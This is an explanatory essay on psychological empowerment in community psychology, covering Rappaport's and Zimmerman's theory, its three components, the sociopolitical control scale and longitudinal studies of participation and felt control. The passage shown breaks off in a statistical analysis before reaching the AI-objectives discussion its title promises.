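# Psychological empowerment in community psychology, and what AI objectives that maximize control leave out

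## What psychological empowerment means and how its three components fit together

Psychological empowerment is a concept from community psychology, which studies people together with the neighborhoods, organizations and institutions around them. An empowered person believes they can influence a particular situation, understands how it works, and acts to change it. Community psychologists call these the intrapersonal, interactional and behavioral components. For example, a tenant with a broken boiler may feel confident dealing with her landlord. She is better placed if she also knows which city office can fine him, and better still if she phones that office and gets her neighbors to phone too.

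The word "empowerment" has spread well beyond this use. Perkins and Zimmerman (1995), in *Empowerment Theory, Research, and Application*, searched the titles and abstracts of the psychological literature for "empower" and found 96 articles from 1974 to 1986, then 686 journal articles and 283 book chapters from 1987 through 1993. They worried that without more careful definition the concept would stay a "warm and fuzzy, one-size-fits-all" idea. Workplace researchers use "psychological empowerment" to mean four beliefs an employee may hold about a job: that it has meaning, that they are competent at it, that they decide how to do it, and that it has an impact. AI researchers use "empowerment" for a mathematical measure of how far an agent's actions determine future states of the modelled world, and some of them train assistants to increase it for the people they assist.

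### From prevention to empowerment

Community psychology became a field of its own in the United States in May 1965, at a conference in Swampscott, Massachusetts. According to Tebes (2016), the organizers called the meeting to work out how to train psychologists for community mental health, which was pressing because a 1963 law had made mental health centers a federal priority. Of the 39 participants, 38 were white men, and most worked in mental health. They found the new centers inspiring but confining, and the meeting outgrew its original purpose. They wanted to prevent problems and to work on social problems with no obvious link to mental illness, so they described psychologists as "social change agents". The reasoning, according to EBSCO's *Community psychology*, is that many mental health difficulties arise from a poor fit between a person and their environment rather than from a deficiency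 in the person.

Prevention became the new field's favorite strategy, but Julian Rappaport, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, objected to how his colleagues practiced it. Perkins (2010), in *Empowerment*, summarizes Rappaport's 1981 argument that programs designed by experts and managed by professionals tend to treat people in distress as little more than their needs, passive, childlike and unable to act well in their own interest. Rappaport distrusted advocacy on other people's behalf for much the same reason. He thought people may sometimes need help or expert advice, but should have as large a part as possible in designing and controlling the help they get. He argued that this was both just and more practical. Balcazar, Keys and Vryhof put the proposal more plainly in their textbook chapter, *Empowerment*, saying that people who have been denied a fair share of power should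 get help understanding why and gaining more of it.

Colleagues understood Rappaport to be telling community psychologists to give up prevention. In *Terms of Empowerment/Exemplars of Prevention*, Rappaport (1987) conceded that he had seemed to say so and that this had been a mistake. He corrected it with a distinction from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, between a scientific community's exemplars, which are concrete solutions that show newcomers how to approach a problem, and its subject, the phenomena its theories are about. Prevention is an exemplar. Public health specialists, for example, spend their days preventing illness, but their goal is a healthy place to live. Rappaport proposed that empowerment should be community psychology's subject, and he used a proverb to show why prevention could not be. A stitch in time may save nine, but if a tailor sews a dress's pockets shut,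 doing it early does not make the dress any better for carrying things. Likewise, a prevention program can start early and still be designed as if the people it serves were to blame for their troubles.

Rappaport defined empowerment broadly, as the process by which people, organizations and communities gain mastery over their affairs. He rejected positive mental health and competence as alternative subjects because both focus on the individual and make it easy to blame that person. Part of his case is true by definition, since he used "empowerment" to name whatever community psychologists want to understand and bring about. His argument from the dictionary is stronger. Dictionaries define "empower" as to give someone power or authority, or to enable or permit them, and he noticed that both definitions leave open what the person may now do, so someone has to specify it. A person gains authority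 over some specific thing, with limits, and whether a gain in one area of life carries over to another is a question for research.

The word's vagueness also made it politically useful. Perkins traces its current sense to Barbara Solomon's 1976 book on social work in oppressed Black communities. A year later, Peter Berger and Richard Neuhaus argued in a monograph for the American Enterprise Institute that churches and voluntary associations should take over from government programs. Politicians on the left and right have since adopted the word, and Perkins finds most of their usage so superficial that it is meaningless.

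### Levels, processes and outcomes

Rappaport argued that empowerment happens at several levels of analysis, and that change at one level leads to change at the others. Psychologists usually distinguish the individual, organizational and community levels. At each level, Perkins and Zimmerman separate empowering processes (the experiences and arrangements through which people gain influence) from empowered outcomes (the measurable results). They give the following examples.

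| Level | Empowering processes | Empowered outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Taking part in community organizations | Perceived control in specific situations; skill at mobilizing resources |
| Organization | Collective decision making; shared leadership | Growth; networks with other organizations; leverage over policy |
| Community | Collective action to reach government, media and other resources | Pluralism; coalitions of organizations; resources that residents can get at |

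Perceived control is the belief that one can affect what happens, whether or not one can.

Psychological empowerment belongs entirely to the top row. The intrapersonal, interactional and behavioral components are all parts of one person's empowerment, so an organization has no intrapersonal component. The components are easy to confuse with the levels because there are three of each. The interactional component refers to what an individual understands, though its name suggests something that happens between people.

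Perkins and Zimmerman say that an empowered organization or community is more than a collection of empowered individuals. In *Taking Aim on Empowerment Research*, Zimmerman (1990) also distinguished empowering organizations, which raise the psychological empowerment of their members, from empowered ones, which survive and influence policy. A reading group for new immigrants might greatly help its members and have no effect on the city, while a well-connected lobby might win votes even though its members only pay dues. Because improving one quality may not improve the other, Zimmerman wanted interventions to target each separately.

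Perkins and Zimmerman included a study of a farming cooperative in Nicaragua in the same journal issue as their article. Kroeker spent seven months there as a participant observer. The members shared broadly in decisions, and the cooperative met their immediate needs. But local service providers often thought it was badly organized, and the national political situation in 1989 mostly worked against it. Any gains the members made had little effect beyond the cooperative.

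Perkins prefers to treat empowerment as a process rather than an outcome, because in his view far too many studies have looked at how to make people feel empowered and too few at how people gain the power to improve their conditions. His complaint about what researchers chose to measure is fair, but they still need outcomes to tell whether a process is empowering.

### The three components

Zimmerman set out the three components in his own article in that 1995 issue. He had laid the groundwork five years earlier by rejecting the idea that empowerment is a personality trait, which a person has a certain amount of and carries from place to place, like extraversion. He thought this view might be antithetical to empowerment because it leaves out the setting. Psychological empowerment describes a person in a setting, so the description may change if the setting does. He was equally unwilling to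 drop the individual level, as some of his colleagues' criticisms might have led the field to do. The aim was to learn how what goes on in a person's mind interacts with what goes on around them.

The intrapersonal component consists of a person's beliefs about their ability to influence a given setting. Perkins lists its contents as perceived control within a particular domain, self-efficacy, motivation to control, perceived competence and mastery. Some of these overlap. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out a particular action. A woman can have it without perceived control if she is sure she can give a good speech but equally sure the council will ignore it. Motivation to control is the desire to have influence at all, and plenty of people feel capable of running the parents' association but don't want to. Perceived control can vary by domain, so the same woman may feel in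 command at her union branch and helpless in a hospital. The intrapersonal component is the easiest to measure with questionnaires, since researchers can ask people about their beliefs directly.

The interactional component is a person's understanding of who and what affects outcomes in a setting, which resources a change would need, and how to get them. A central idea here is the causal agent, which Zimmerman took from the psychologists Stanley Sue and Nolan Zane. A causal agent is any factor that influences decisions on which the well-being of people, organizations or communities depends. It can be a person such as a mayor or landlord, a resource such as money, an event such as a flood, or a toxic chemical in the water supply.

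Zimmerman gives the example of residents who want to stop toxic dumping. They face at least two causal agents, the elected officials and the company's executives, who respond to different pressures. A petition from registered voters may sway an official, who needs their votes. An executive doesn't depend on votes, and may be bothered more by a protest march through his neighborhood or a boycott of the company's product. An empowered resident knows who the causal agents are and what influences each of them.

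This is why Zimmerman called the interactional component the bridge between believing and acting. Confident residents who lack this knowledge may take their petition to the executive, but nothing connects their confidence to an action that could work. With understanding, they can identify such an action or decide not to act for now. In Zimmerman's account, empowered people know that they can fight or retreat, organize or wait, though they may still choose badly. He did not settle in 1990 how accurate their understanding has to be. If any firmly held picture of the local power structure is enough, the interactional component is only another set of beliefs. But his dumping example makes sense only if the residents are roughly right about that structure.

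The three components need not develop in the order of confidence, understanding and action. Balcazar and colleagues start with understanding. They draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who argued that people living under oppression often adopt their oppressors' view of them and attribute their position to fate or bad luck. People who believe this have little reason to feel capable of anything. In this account, empowerment begins when people understand the reasons for their situation and see that acting on it matters.

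The behavioral component is what a person does to influence outcomes, such as joining a group, organizing, or speaking up at a hearing. Zimmerman writes that, depending on the person, mastery may mean swaying a city council, coping with a divorce, or keeping up a life outside an institution. Perkins notes that researchers have generally measured this component separately, under other names such as citizen participation and civic engagement.

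The table above lists taking part in community organizations as an empowering process, which produces psychological empowerment, but participation is also a large part of the behavioral component of psychological empowerment itself. A correlation between attending meetings and perceived control could therefore mean that a process leads to an outcome, or that two parts of one outcome go together. Zimmerman would say that participation builds a sense of control, which in turn leads people to participate. That is plausible, and it means a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

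Balcazar and colleagues use the life of Ed Roberts, the disability rights campaigner, as their case of psychological empowerment, and it shows the components working together. Roberts became severely paralyzed when he was young, and his mother taught him to speak up for what he needed. When a high school administrator threatened to withhold his diploma because he had not completed driver's training or physical education, which he physically could not do, Roberts fought the decision. At the University of California, Berkeley, he had to fight both the university and his rehabilitation counselor for support. He went on to press for curb cuts that would let wheelchairs through, and he helped to create the first student-led disability services program in the United States. His actions are the easiest part to see, but the campaign for curb cuts also depended on his unusual understanding that physical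 barriers were part of what kept him out, and that someone with a budget could remove them.

Zimmerman arranged the three components in what measurement theorists call a nomological network. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for psychological qualities that nobody can observe directly. A theorist writes down how the hidden quality should relate to its own parts, to other qualities, and to things a researcher can record. Finding the expected relations supports both the theory and the measures, while failing to find them means that at least one is wrong. Psychological empowerment, for instance, ought to go with more willingness to lead and less alienation, meaning a feeling of isolation, powerlessness and lack of shared norms. Rappaport reports that Zimmerman's doctoral research found both relations among students and community residents. Under this approach, the three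 components should also be related enough to justify one name but distinct enough to justify separating them.

### Self-efficacy, self-esteem and authority

Self-efficacy is the related concept most often confused with psychological empowerment, because it is part of the intrapersonal component. Perkins argues that if empowerment were only a matter of individual control, psychologists would not need the term, because self-efficacy, locus of control and several other concepts would already describe it. Balcazar and colleagues go further and do not count a rise in self-efficacy as empowerment unless it brings real change in a person's life. A training course that leaves people feeling capable, but changes neither what they know about their town nor what they do there, has affected only part of the intrapersonal component.

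Self-esteem is further from psychological empowerment because it is a general judgment of one's own worth, not tied to any particular setting. A person can have high self-esteem without knowing how the local school board sets its budget or intending to find out, and campaigners who know the zoning code in detail do not always think well of themselves.

Authority is the right to decide, which an office or a law confers. A newly appointed manager has it on the first morning but may lack confidence and understand little about the workplace. Zimmerman's 1990 article allows for the opposite case, in which an empowered person may have no real power in the political sense but still understand what choices are open in different situations. This is hard to reconcile with the dictionary definition that Rappaport began from, in which to empower means to give authority. Rappaport wanted more research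 on the relation between actual and perceived power. He cited a school where teachers kept actual control after the school brought students into its policy making.

### Two organizations, two sets of measures

Zimmerman illustrated the framework with two groups that have little in common, members of a voluntary service organization and members of a mutual help organization for people with chronic mental illness. Members of a service organization work unpaid on local problems. In a mutual help organization, people with the same difficulty support one another without professionals in charge.

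Rappaport, Zimmerman and their colleagues had followed an organization of this second sort in Illinois. Its members ran everything themselves, and most had a history of psychiatric hospitalization. In less than four years it grew from a handful of groups to almost 100. It deliberately created more roles than it had people to fill them, so that members whom outsiders expected to be incompetent had real responsibilities. Rappaport describes how some people came to meetings and social events, which helped them to go on living in the community. Others learned to support their peers as well as receive help. Still others took on formal roles, and some of those went on to represent the organization in the outside world.

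The table sets out what a researcher might look for in each group. The headings are the same. Almost nothing beneath them is.

| Component | Member of a voluntary service organization | Member of a mutual help organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrapersonal | Confidence in leading others and influencing local policy; a sense of civic duty | Confidence in running one's own daily life; a sense of being useful to others in the group |
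| Interactional | Knowing which officials and businesses decide an issue, what moves them, and where to find money and allies | Knowing how to get help from mental health services, what makes a bad spell more likely, and how to support someone else |
| Behavioral | Attending meetings, recruiting neighbors, chairing a committee, lobbying | Living outside the hospital, attending meetings, helping a peer, taking on a role in the group |

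For the intrapersonal row, a sensible measure for the service organization would be sociopolitical control, meaning perceived control in public life, usually assessed as confidence in leading and in influencing policy. Someone who left a psychiatric ward last month would probably score low on the same questions. They might still score low a year later, when they have a flat, a routine and two friends who call when things go badly. By any reasonable reading of Rappaport's definition, this person has gained mastery over their affairs, but the questionnaire would miss it.

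The behavioral row has the opposite problem. Living outside a hospital is a considerable achievement for some members of the mutual help organization, but practically all members of the service organization do it, so a question about it would barely distinguish one of them from another.

The problem is worse for the interactional component, because no general test can measure whether people understand the causal agents in their lives. Those agents differ from place to place, so a researcher has to identify them locally before writing any questions, and the members probably know more about them than the researcher does. This is one reason Zimmerman pressed for interviews, case histories and participant observation alongside surveys. He admired a study in which Charles Kieffer interviewed grassroots leaders, wrote summaries, and asked the leaders to comment on them.

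### Why there is no universal scale

Zimmerman assumed that psychological empowerment differs between people, between settings, and over time, so he concluded in 1995 that a universal, global measure of it may be neither feasible nor appropriate.

Psychological empowerment takes different forms for different people, as the two organizations show, and it also varies with age and culture. Perkins and Zimmerman mention an urban teenager who tries to exert some control over his neighborhood by confronting a local gang. On a checklist for adults, taking a stand against a local threat would count in his favor. But it may create a new and more dangerous problem for him, and a sound understanding of his situation might well lead him to decide against it.

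Psychological empowerment varies between settings because, as Rappaport noted from the dictionary definition, a person always gains authority over a specific thing. A nurse may have real influence on her ward and none in her apartment building, and an average of the two would not describe her in either place. Empowerment also rises and falls over time, and Zimmerman denied that there is an absolute threshold past which a person counts as empowered. Kieffer's leaders had passed through several phases between feeling powerless and leading, so a measure that suits someone in an early phase may be of little use for the same person ten years later.

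Letting every team build its own measure could make the theory impossible to refute, because any disappointing result could be blamed on a poor measure. Zimmerman's answer was to keep the measures local and the theory general. The content under each heading varies, but the headings and the relations between them in the nomological network should hold everywhere. Rappaport had reported a similar hypothesis from his work with Kenneth Maton on a religious community. They expected common processes to lead to empowerment in different settings, judged by criteria specific to each setting's goals. The theory can still be refuted, because the three-part concept would be in doubt if understanding and action turned out to be unrelated to perceived control in many well-studied settings.

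Zimmerman's own early data are somewhat at odds with his view. His doctoral research covered students and residents in a wide range of organizations, including self-help groups for former mental patients and both liberal and conservative political groups. In both samples he found a single consistent dimension of empowerment, which combined civic duty, political efficacy and perceived personal competence. So some measures do work across groups. But he used cognitive, motivational and personality measures, which are mostly intrapersonal. One questionnaire may well be able to measure people's beliefs about themselves in many groups, but it does not follow that one test could cover both what a tenant needs to know about housing inspectors and what a former patient needs to know about the mental health system.

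Results from local measures do not generalize, and Zimmerman accepted this limitation. Mean scores from a neighborhood association and a patients' group are not on the same scale, so they can't show which members are more empowered. If a program raises scores in one place, that is only weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere. This will frustrate policy makers who want to rank programs. Researchers can still compare across settings whether people who feel more in control also understand more and do more.

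## The studies that linked taking part with a sense of control

Zimmerman's three components grew out of survey research on whether people who take part in community life feel more in control than people who don't. Zimmerman (1986) reported three studies of this question in *Citizen Participation, Perceived Control, and Psychological Empowerment*, and Zimmerman and Rappaport (1988) published them as a journal article under the same title. At that stage, Zimmerman defined psychological empowerment as acting to gain mastery and perceiving that one can influence one's surroundings. The definition did not yet include understanding.

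### Eleven measures and one dimension

All three studies used the same eleven measures, including measures of civic duty, political efficacy (the belief that one can affect politics) and personal competence. They differed in how Zimmerman sorted people into groups.

He began with a laboratory procedure that showed whether people presented themselves as willing to get involved in a situation that mattered to them personally, one that mattered to their community, both, or neither. The next study sorted people by their actual involvement in community activities and organizations, and the last repeated this with a different population.

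In each study, people who took part more scored higher on the measures. The laboratory results were similar but weaker, as one might expect, since saying that one would get involved takes little effort. The laboratory study also could not show what causes what, because it did not randomly assign people to have more or less control. They sorted themselves by their answers, much as people in the other two studies had by joining things or staying home.

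Comparing groups on eleven measures one at a time would give eleven overlapping answers, so Zimmerman used canonical analysis. The method combines the measures into a single score for each person:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁*

Each *x* is the person's result on one measure, and each *w* is a weight that is the same for everybody. A computer picks the weights that separate the groups as sharply as possible, which means making the differences between groups large relative to the differences among people within a group. It then looks for a second set of weights, giving a score uncorrelated with the first, that separates the groups in some way the first score missed, and so on. (The 1988 article calls the method discriminant function analysis. When one side of the comparison is membership in a group, the two come to the same calculation.)

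Four groups allow up to three such scores, but only one was statistically significant, in both samples and however Zimmerman measured participation. The groups differed along a single dimension from less to more, which he called psychological empowerment. A second score would have been needed if, for example, people who act only on personal matters had been high on competence and low on civic duty, and people who act only on community matters had been the reverse.

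Participants' higher scores are not evidence for the theory, because the computer chose the weights to make them higher. The fact that one dimension was enough each time is better evidence. So is the fact that the score rose with leadership and fell with alienation, since neither measure was used to choose the weights. The relation with alienation is weaker evidence than it looks, because alienation partly means powerlessness, and a person who reports a good deal of control can hardly also report feeling powerless. The relation with leadership depends less on this kind of overlap in meaning.

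### A random sample in Detroit

Students and members of organizations are easy to study, but they don't represent a whole city. In 1992 Zimmerman, Barbara Israel, Amy Schulz and Barry Checkoway used the Detroit Area Study, a large survey of randomly selected people in the city and its suburbs. The survey could include people whom a researcher recruiting through community groups would never meet.

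Again, a single dimension combined the measures of perceived control and distinguished people who participated more from those who participated less. This time, the researchers interpreted it as only the intrapersonal component of psychological empowerment, with participation as the behavioral component. Four years earlier, the same kind of score had represented the whole concept. The narrower interpretation is better because the measures covered perceived control.

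In the Detroit analysis, taking part also seemed to go with a larger difference in perceived control among African Americans than among white residents. One explanation is that a block club or a church committee does more for the confidence of people who have little say in other institutions. If so, programs that draw people into community organizations should do the most for Black residents. But joining may instead take more confidence for people who have reason to expect officials to ignore them. In that case, the people who join are already confident, and the organization adds nothing. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different consequences for program design.

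A 1995 study by the same four researchers, with Schulz as lead author, separated perceived control into three levels: the individual, the organization and the community. A woman may think that she can do little about her street alone, that her tenants' association can do quite a lot, and that the neighborhood as a whole has no influence on city government. A single question about "control" would not distinguish these beliefs. All three still describe the individual, and a member's high opinion of her association's influence does not show that it has any. This study, too, found that participation was associated with perceived control.

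### The sociopolitical control scale

Using eleven measures at a time is cumbersome, and most of them were not written with community life in mind. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus had already begun to address this in 1983 with a more specific questionnaire. UBC Sauder's *Spheres of Control* describes its 30 items, ten for each of three spheres of life. The personal items include "When I get what I want it's usually because I worked hard for it." The interpersonal items deal with control over other people in pairs and groups. The sociopolitical items deal with events and institutions, and include "With enough effort we can wipe out political corruption."

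Agreeing with that last statement shows faith in collective effort but reveals very little about whether the person expects to have any influence herself. In 1991 Zimmerman and J. H. Zahniser refined measures of this sort into the sociopolitical control scale, which became a standard way to measure the intrapersonal component. People rate its 17 items on a six-point range from strongly disagree to strongly agree. EMERGE, a collection of empowerment measures at the University of California San Diego, lists the items in two parts. It labels the first political competence, but most researchers call that part leadership competence.

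| Part | Number of items | A sample item | A sample item that counts in reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership competence | 8 | "I can usually organize people to get things done" | "I find it very hard to talk in front of a group" |
| Policy control | 9 | There are plenty of ways for people like me to influence the government (paraphrased) | "Most public officials wouldn't listen to me no matter what I did" |

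The scale's two parts, leadership competence and policy control, measure different things. A union organizer may be excellent at running a meeting and still believe that the legislature won't listen to her. *Neoliberal Economic Policies' Effects on Perceptions of Social Justice and Sociopolitical Participation*, a study of Portugal that uses the scale, reviews earlier findings that support measuring the two separately. Policy control mattered more than leadership competence for whether people took part at school and thought school important. The same review reports that education affects both parts of the scale. More educated people also tend to join more groups, so schooling may explain some of the correlation between participation and felt control.

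Another problem with the policy control items is that someone who disagrees that officials would ignore her gets a higher score, whether or not they do ignore her. If she then attends hearings for a year and learns that the council decides everything beforehand, her score should fall, and she would look less empowered even though she was better informed.

Researchers later tested whether the 17 items form two groups. Peterson, Lowe and colleagues, in *Measuring the intrapersonal component of psychological empowerment*, used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states beforehand which items belong together and then checks how closely the answers match. They used two samples, the first of 316 people. They also looked for method bias, which arises when the form of a question, as well as its content, affects the answers. Reverse-scored items are a likely source. People who tend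 to agree with whatever they read will seem confident on "I can usually organize people" and timid on "I find it very hard to talk in front of a group", so items can cluster by wording as well as by subject. The revised version kept leadership competence and policy control as its two parts. Both were reliable and related to community involvement as expected.

### Which comes first

By the early 1990s, studies of several samples had found that people who take part feel more in control, but had not established which came first. Zimmerman expected each to influence the other, and he called the effect of participation on perceived control "learned hopefulness". The name plays on learned helplessness, the finding that people and animals may stop trying after they repeatedly fail to affect what happens to them. In learned hopefulness, trying to exert control makes people feel more capable of it.

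David Chavis and Abraham Wandersman followed residents of neighborhoods with block associations over time, so their data could help show the direction of influence. Zimmerman, commenting on their 1990 article in the same journal issue, interpreted the results as showing that participation and a sense of personal power influenced each other, as did participation and sense of community, the feeling of belonging among one's neighbors. Sense of community had some direct effect on residents' involvement and a stronger effect on their perceived control and their view of their surroundings.

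However, participation was not correlated with how much power residents thought their group had, and they could gain a sense of personal control without seeing any change in the group's power. Zimmerman took this as support for his distinction between empowering and empowered organizations. It also means that a rise in perceived control is poor evidence that people have gained actual control.

The most direct test came in 2011, when Brian Christens, Andrew Peterson and Paul Speer used what statisticians call a cross-lagged panel design. Researchers survey the same people at least twice and ask both questions each time. They then estimate two equations together:

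*control at time 2 = a × control at time 1 + b × participation at time 1 + error*

*participation at time 2 = c × participation at time 1 + d × control at time 1 + error*

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how far people keep their position relative to everyone else. If *b* is positive, then of two people who felt equally in control at the start, the one who took part more tends to feel more in control later. If *d* is positive, then of two people who took part equally, the one who felt more in control tends to take part more later. Christens, Peterson and Speer also used latent constructs, estimating each quality from the answers to several items so that an error on any one item counts for less. They concluded that participation influences the intrapersonal component of psychological empowerment.

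The same researchers later followed people in grassroots organizing in five American cities and compared them with a sample of their neighbors (Speer, Christens and Peterson, 2021, *Participation in community organizing*). They looked at whether the organizing participants changed more over time than the neighbors did. This was a demanding comparison because many of the neighbors belonged to other voluntary groups, such as school or neighborhood associations, rather than staying home. The researchers concluded that organizing raises both psychological empowerment and civic engagement over time. This is the strongest evidence so far that taking part changes people, though the participants had chosen to organize, and people who join organizing campaigns may have been growing more confident anyway.

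Other studies of related questions have found different results. *Directionality of the associations* (2014) surveyed 818 healthcare workers three times, a year apart. It used "psychological empowerment" in the workplace sense, meaning beliefs about one's own job, and found that these beliefs predicted how involved employees later became. The overall scores did not support the reverse path, from involvement to later beliefs. Employees can't stay away from work as easily as residents can stay away from a block association, so participation may have less to add. But the result shows that feeling capable can come before involvement.

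*Exploring the Relationship Between Non-institutionalized Political Participation and Political Efficacy* followed students from Grade 7 to Grade 8 and found no significant path in either direction between efficacy and political activity outside elections and parties, such as protests and petitions. The strongest cross-lagged path ran from students' belief in their own political abilities to their later participation, with a standardized coefficient of 0.17 and a *p*-value of 0.19, which is too uncertain to establish an effect or rule one out. Students' belief in their own abilities was fairly stable from one year to the next (0.63), but their belief that the political system would respond to them was much less stable (0.36). If the same is true of adults, policy control could be the part of the sociopolitical control scale that is easier to raise or lower.

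### Why the lagged studies don't settle it

*Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* (Usami, Todo and Murayama, 2019) discusses statisticians' criticism that estimates from the cross-lagged design mix up differences between people with changes within a person. Suppose that Ana tends to attend meetings and feel confident, that Ben tends to do neither, and that neither of them ever really changes. Ana's survey answers still vary around her usual level, so last year's confidence score measures that level imperfectly. Her attendance last year then helps to predict her confidence this year, even after the model takes account of last year's confidence, because it is another clue to what kind of person she is. The model gives a positive *b*, and a reader may wrongly conclude that attending meetings made her confident.

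The usual fix is to compare each person with their own long-run average. Researchers can then test whether people feel more in control than usual after a month in which they took part more than usual. The method needs at least three rounds of surveys, so a study with two, like the one of seventh graders, can't use it. *Community Identity and Community Participation* (2026) used it with 508 urban residents in China, surveyed three times, a month apart. When people identified with their community more than usual, they went on to take part more than usual, but taking part more than usual did not lead to stronger identification. The study measured identification rather than perceived control, and a month is a short time for taking part in a neighborhood committee to change anyone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the link from participation to a later sense of control would hold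 up under this stricter method.

Timing is a problem for both versions. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) examine models in which two qualities affect each other at the same time point, and question whether current practice can establish lagged effects at all. This matters for community participation because its effects can be immediate. A woman who speaks at a hearing and sees the council change its mind probably feels more capable that evening. If the next survey is a year away, a model that allows only for effects with a year's delay must miss the change or attribute it to something else.

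A convincing answer about cause would require inviting people at random to join an organization and comparing them with similar people who weren't invited. None of these studies did that. They support a solid link between participation and perceived control, with reasonable evidence that community organizing strengthens perceived control and weaker evidence that perceived control leads people to participate. Zimmerman's two-way account fits most of these findings, but it is flexible enough to fit many other results too.

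### Confidence without knowledge

Most of this research reveals very little about whether people understand the setting they are trying to influence. The sociopolitical control scale has items on whether a person can organize others and whether officials would listen, but none on which official decides or who can influence that official. If two tenants with identical scores had the same broken boiler, one might call the housing inspector and the other the fire department.

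In the same 1990 journal issue, another team reported that the most involved members of block associations said they gained more from belonging, including new skills and information. Zimmerman suggested that such learning might help determine whether participation leads to empowerment. But people can say they have learned something without knowing it, and a scale of felt control can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers had to measure the interactional component separately, as *Social Class as Moderator* (Christens, Speer and Peterson) did with 490 people from five community organizing initiatives.

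## Five community organizing initiatives where felt control and understanding of power diverged

Christens, Speer and Peterson (2011) surveyed participants in five initiatives from one national network of congregation-based organizing, in which congregations recruit their members to press for local changes. Two of the initiatives were in the Midwest, two in the East and one in the West, and they ranged from a major metropolitan area to a region of smaller towns and cities. The researchers drew names at random from people who had taken part in at least one organizing activity over the previous two years, and trained interviewers surveyed them by phone for about 20 minutes. The response rate was 47%, giving a sample of 490.

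Two-thirds of the respondents were women, 55% were white and 34% were Black, and half were 55 or older. More than half had a college degree, and only 5% had not finished high school, so "lower social class" in this study mostly means lower within a fairly well-educated group. The sample can't show how these people differ from neighbors who never joined anything, and those who took the 20-minute survey may have been more enthusiastic about organizing than those who refused.

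### Asking people how power works

Zimmerman's residents near the toxic dump needed to know which officials and executives to press, and how. To test such local knowledge by phone in five places, a researcher would need a separate quiz and answer key for each. Paul Speer instead asked people about social power in general, presumably because someone who knows how it usually works is better prepared to deal with it anywhere. He did this in a 2000 article on the intrapersonal and interactional components and in a scale he published with Peterson the same year.

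Speer and Peterson tested their scale on 974 randomly selected people. It covers all three components of psychological empowerment, labeled "emotional" (intrapersonal), "cognitive" (interactional), and "behavioral". Later researchers often use these names too. The cognitive items, which measure understanding, fall into three parts.

| Part | What the statements are about | A sample statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
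| Source of power | Where people get influence from | Working with a group does more to improve a community than working alone (paraphrased) |
| Nature of power | What happens when people try to use it | "changing a community almost always results in conflict" |
| Instruments of power | How influential people get their way | "those with community influence keep many issues out of the news" |

The items on instruments draw attention to kinds of power that are easy to overlook. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people often win by keeping an issue from reaching a vote. Steven Lukes, in his 1974 book *Power: A Radical View*, added that they can shape what other people want. A resident who watches only how council members vote would miss both kinds of power.

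In the five initiatives, people rated how much they agreed with 17 such statements, from 1 (least) to 5 (most), and the average was 4.03. Christens and colleagues measured felt control with an eight-item version of the sociopolitical control scale, and the average was 3.66. They measured community participation by asking how often people did six things, such as attending a meeting to press for a change in city policy, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (about weekly). The average was 1.69, so although everyone had some connection to organizing, most had rarely done these things.

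The alienation measure had seven items. One of those meant to measure powerlessness was "it is frightening to be responsible for the development of a child", which has little to do with city politics. The items were also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability coefficient of 0.57. Perfect consistency would be 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

The researchers measured social class by adding household income and education, each expressed as the number of standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) above or below the sample average. Almost a fifth of the sample declined to give their income, so unless the researchers estimated the missing incomes, the results on class come from about 400 people.

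### The same predictors, two outcomes

Christens and colleagues ran the same set of regressions twice, once to predict felt control and once to predict understanding. A regression estimates how much average scores on the outcome differ for each extra point on one predictor when the other predictors stay the same. The researchers started with participation and alienation, then added social class, and finally added two interaction terms that let the links with participation and alienation differ by class. They checked whether each addition improved the prediction.

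The table gives the results after the second and third steps. An asterisk marks a coefficient that differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05).

| | Felt control, no interaction terms | Felt control, with interaction terms | Understanding, no interaction terms | Understanding, with interaction terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | 0.235* | 0.235* | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Alienation | −0.145* | −0.138* | 0.219* | 0.232* |
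| Social class | 0.135* | 0.061 | −0.027 | −0.157* |
| Class × participation | – | −0.003 | – | −0.030* |
| Class × alienation | – | 0.028 | – | 0.062* |
| Variation explained | 21.7% | 21.8% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

People who took part more felt more in control, as in the earlier studies. Each extra point of participation was associated with about 0.24 more points of felt control, roughly a third of a standard deviation. It was also associated with about 0.02 more points of understanding of power, which is indistinguishable from zero. More alienated people felt less in control but scored higher on understanding.

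The survey may have found no link between participation and understanding for reasons other than a flaw in the theory. Scores for understanding were bunched near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.51, which left little variation for any predictor to explain. Most respondents also participated rarely. Nobody in the sample was new to organizing, so participation may have had its effect before the survey, perhaps at the first few meetings. A 2001 study by Speer and two colleagues had found a link between participation and only one of the three parts of the understanding scale, so a weak link seems more likely than none.

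Still, Zimmerman's account expects the components to go together to some degree, since understanding is supposed to connect confidence to action. Christens and colleagues wrote that either empowerment theory has to be better reconciled with results like theirs, or the measures may not be valid. They leaned toward keeping the measures, because people's feelings and understanding need not change at the same time or rate, and because Rappaport had always described empowerment as paradoxical.

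That is a reasonable point about timing. But if the components can rise together, rise separately or move in opposite directions, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the theory. It would help to predict where the components should diverge, and social class is the best candidate predictor so far.

### What the result on class depends on

Christens and colleagues concluded that people of higher social class feel more in control but understand power less. The finding about felt control is solid. Adding class to the regression raised the share of variation in felt control that it explained from 14.3% to 21.7%, a large increase for a single predictor.

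The evidence for the second half is weaker. Without interaction terms, the coefficient for class on understanding is −0.027, which is not statistically significant. With them, it is −0.157 and significant, but it applies only to people who score zero on both participation and alienation. On the original scales, nobody can score zero, because the lowest possible score is 1. Researchers often avoid this problem by centering, which means subtracting the average from every score so that zero represents an average person. Christens and colleagues do not mention centering participation or alienation, and they appear not to have done it. Adding the interaction terms raises the standard error of the class coefficient, a measure of its uncertainty, from 0.01 to 0.07, which is typical when zero lies outside the data.

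The coefficients in the last column can be combined to give the effect of class for any sort of person:

*effect of one unit of class on understanding = −0.157 − 0.030 × participation + 0.062 × alienation*

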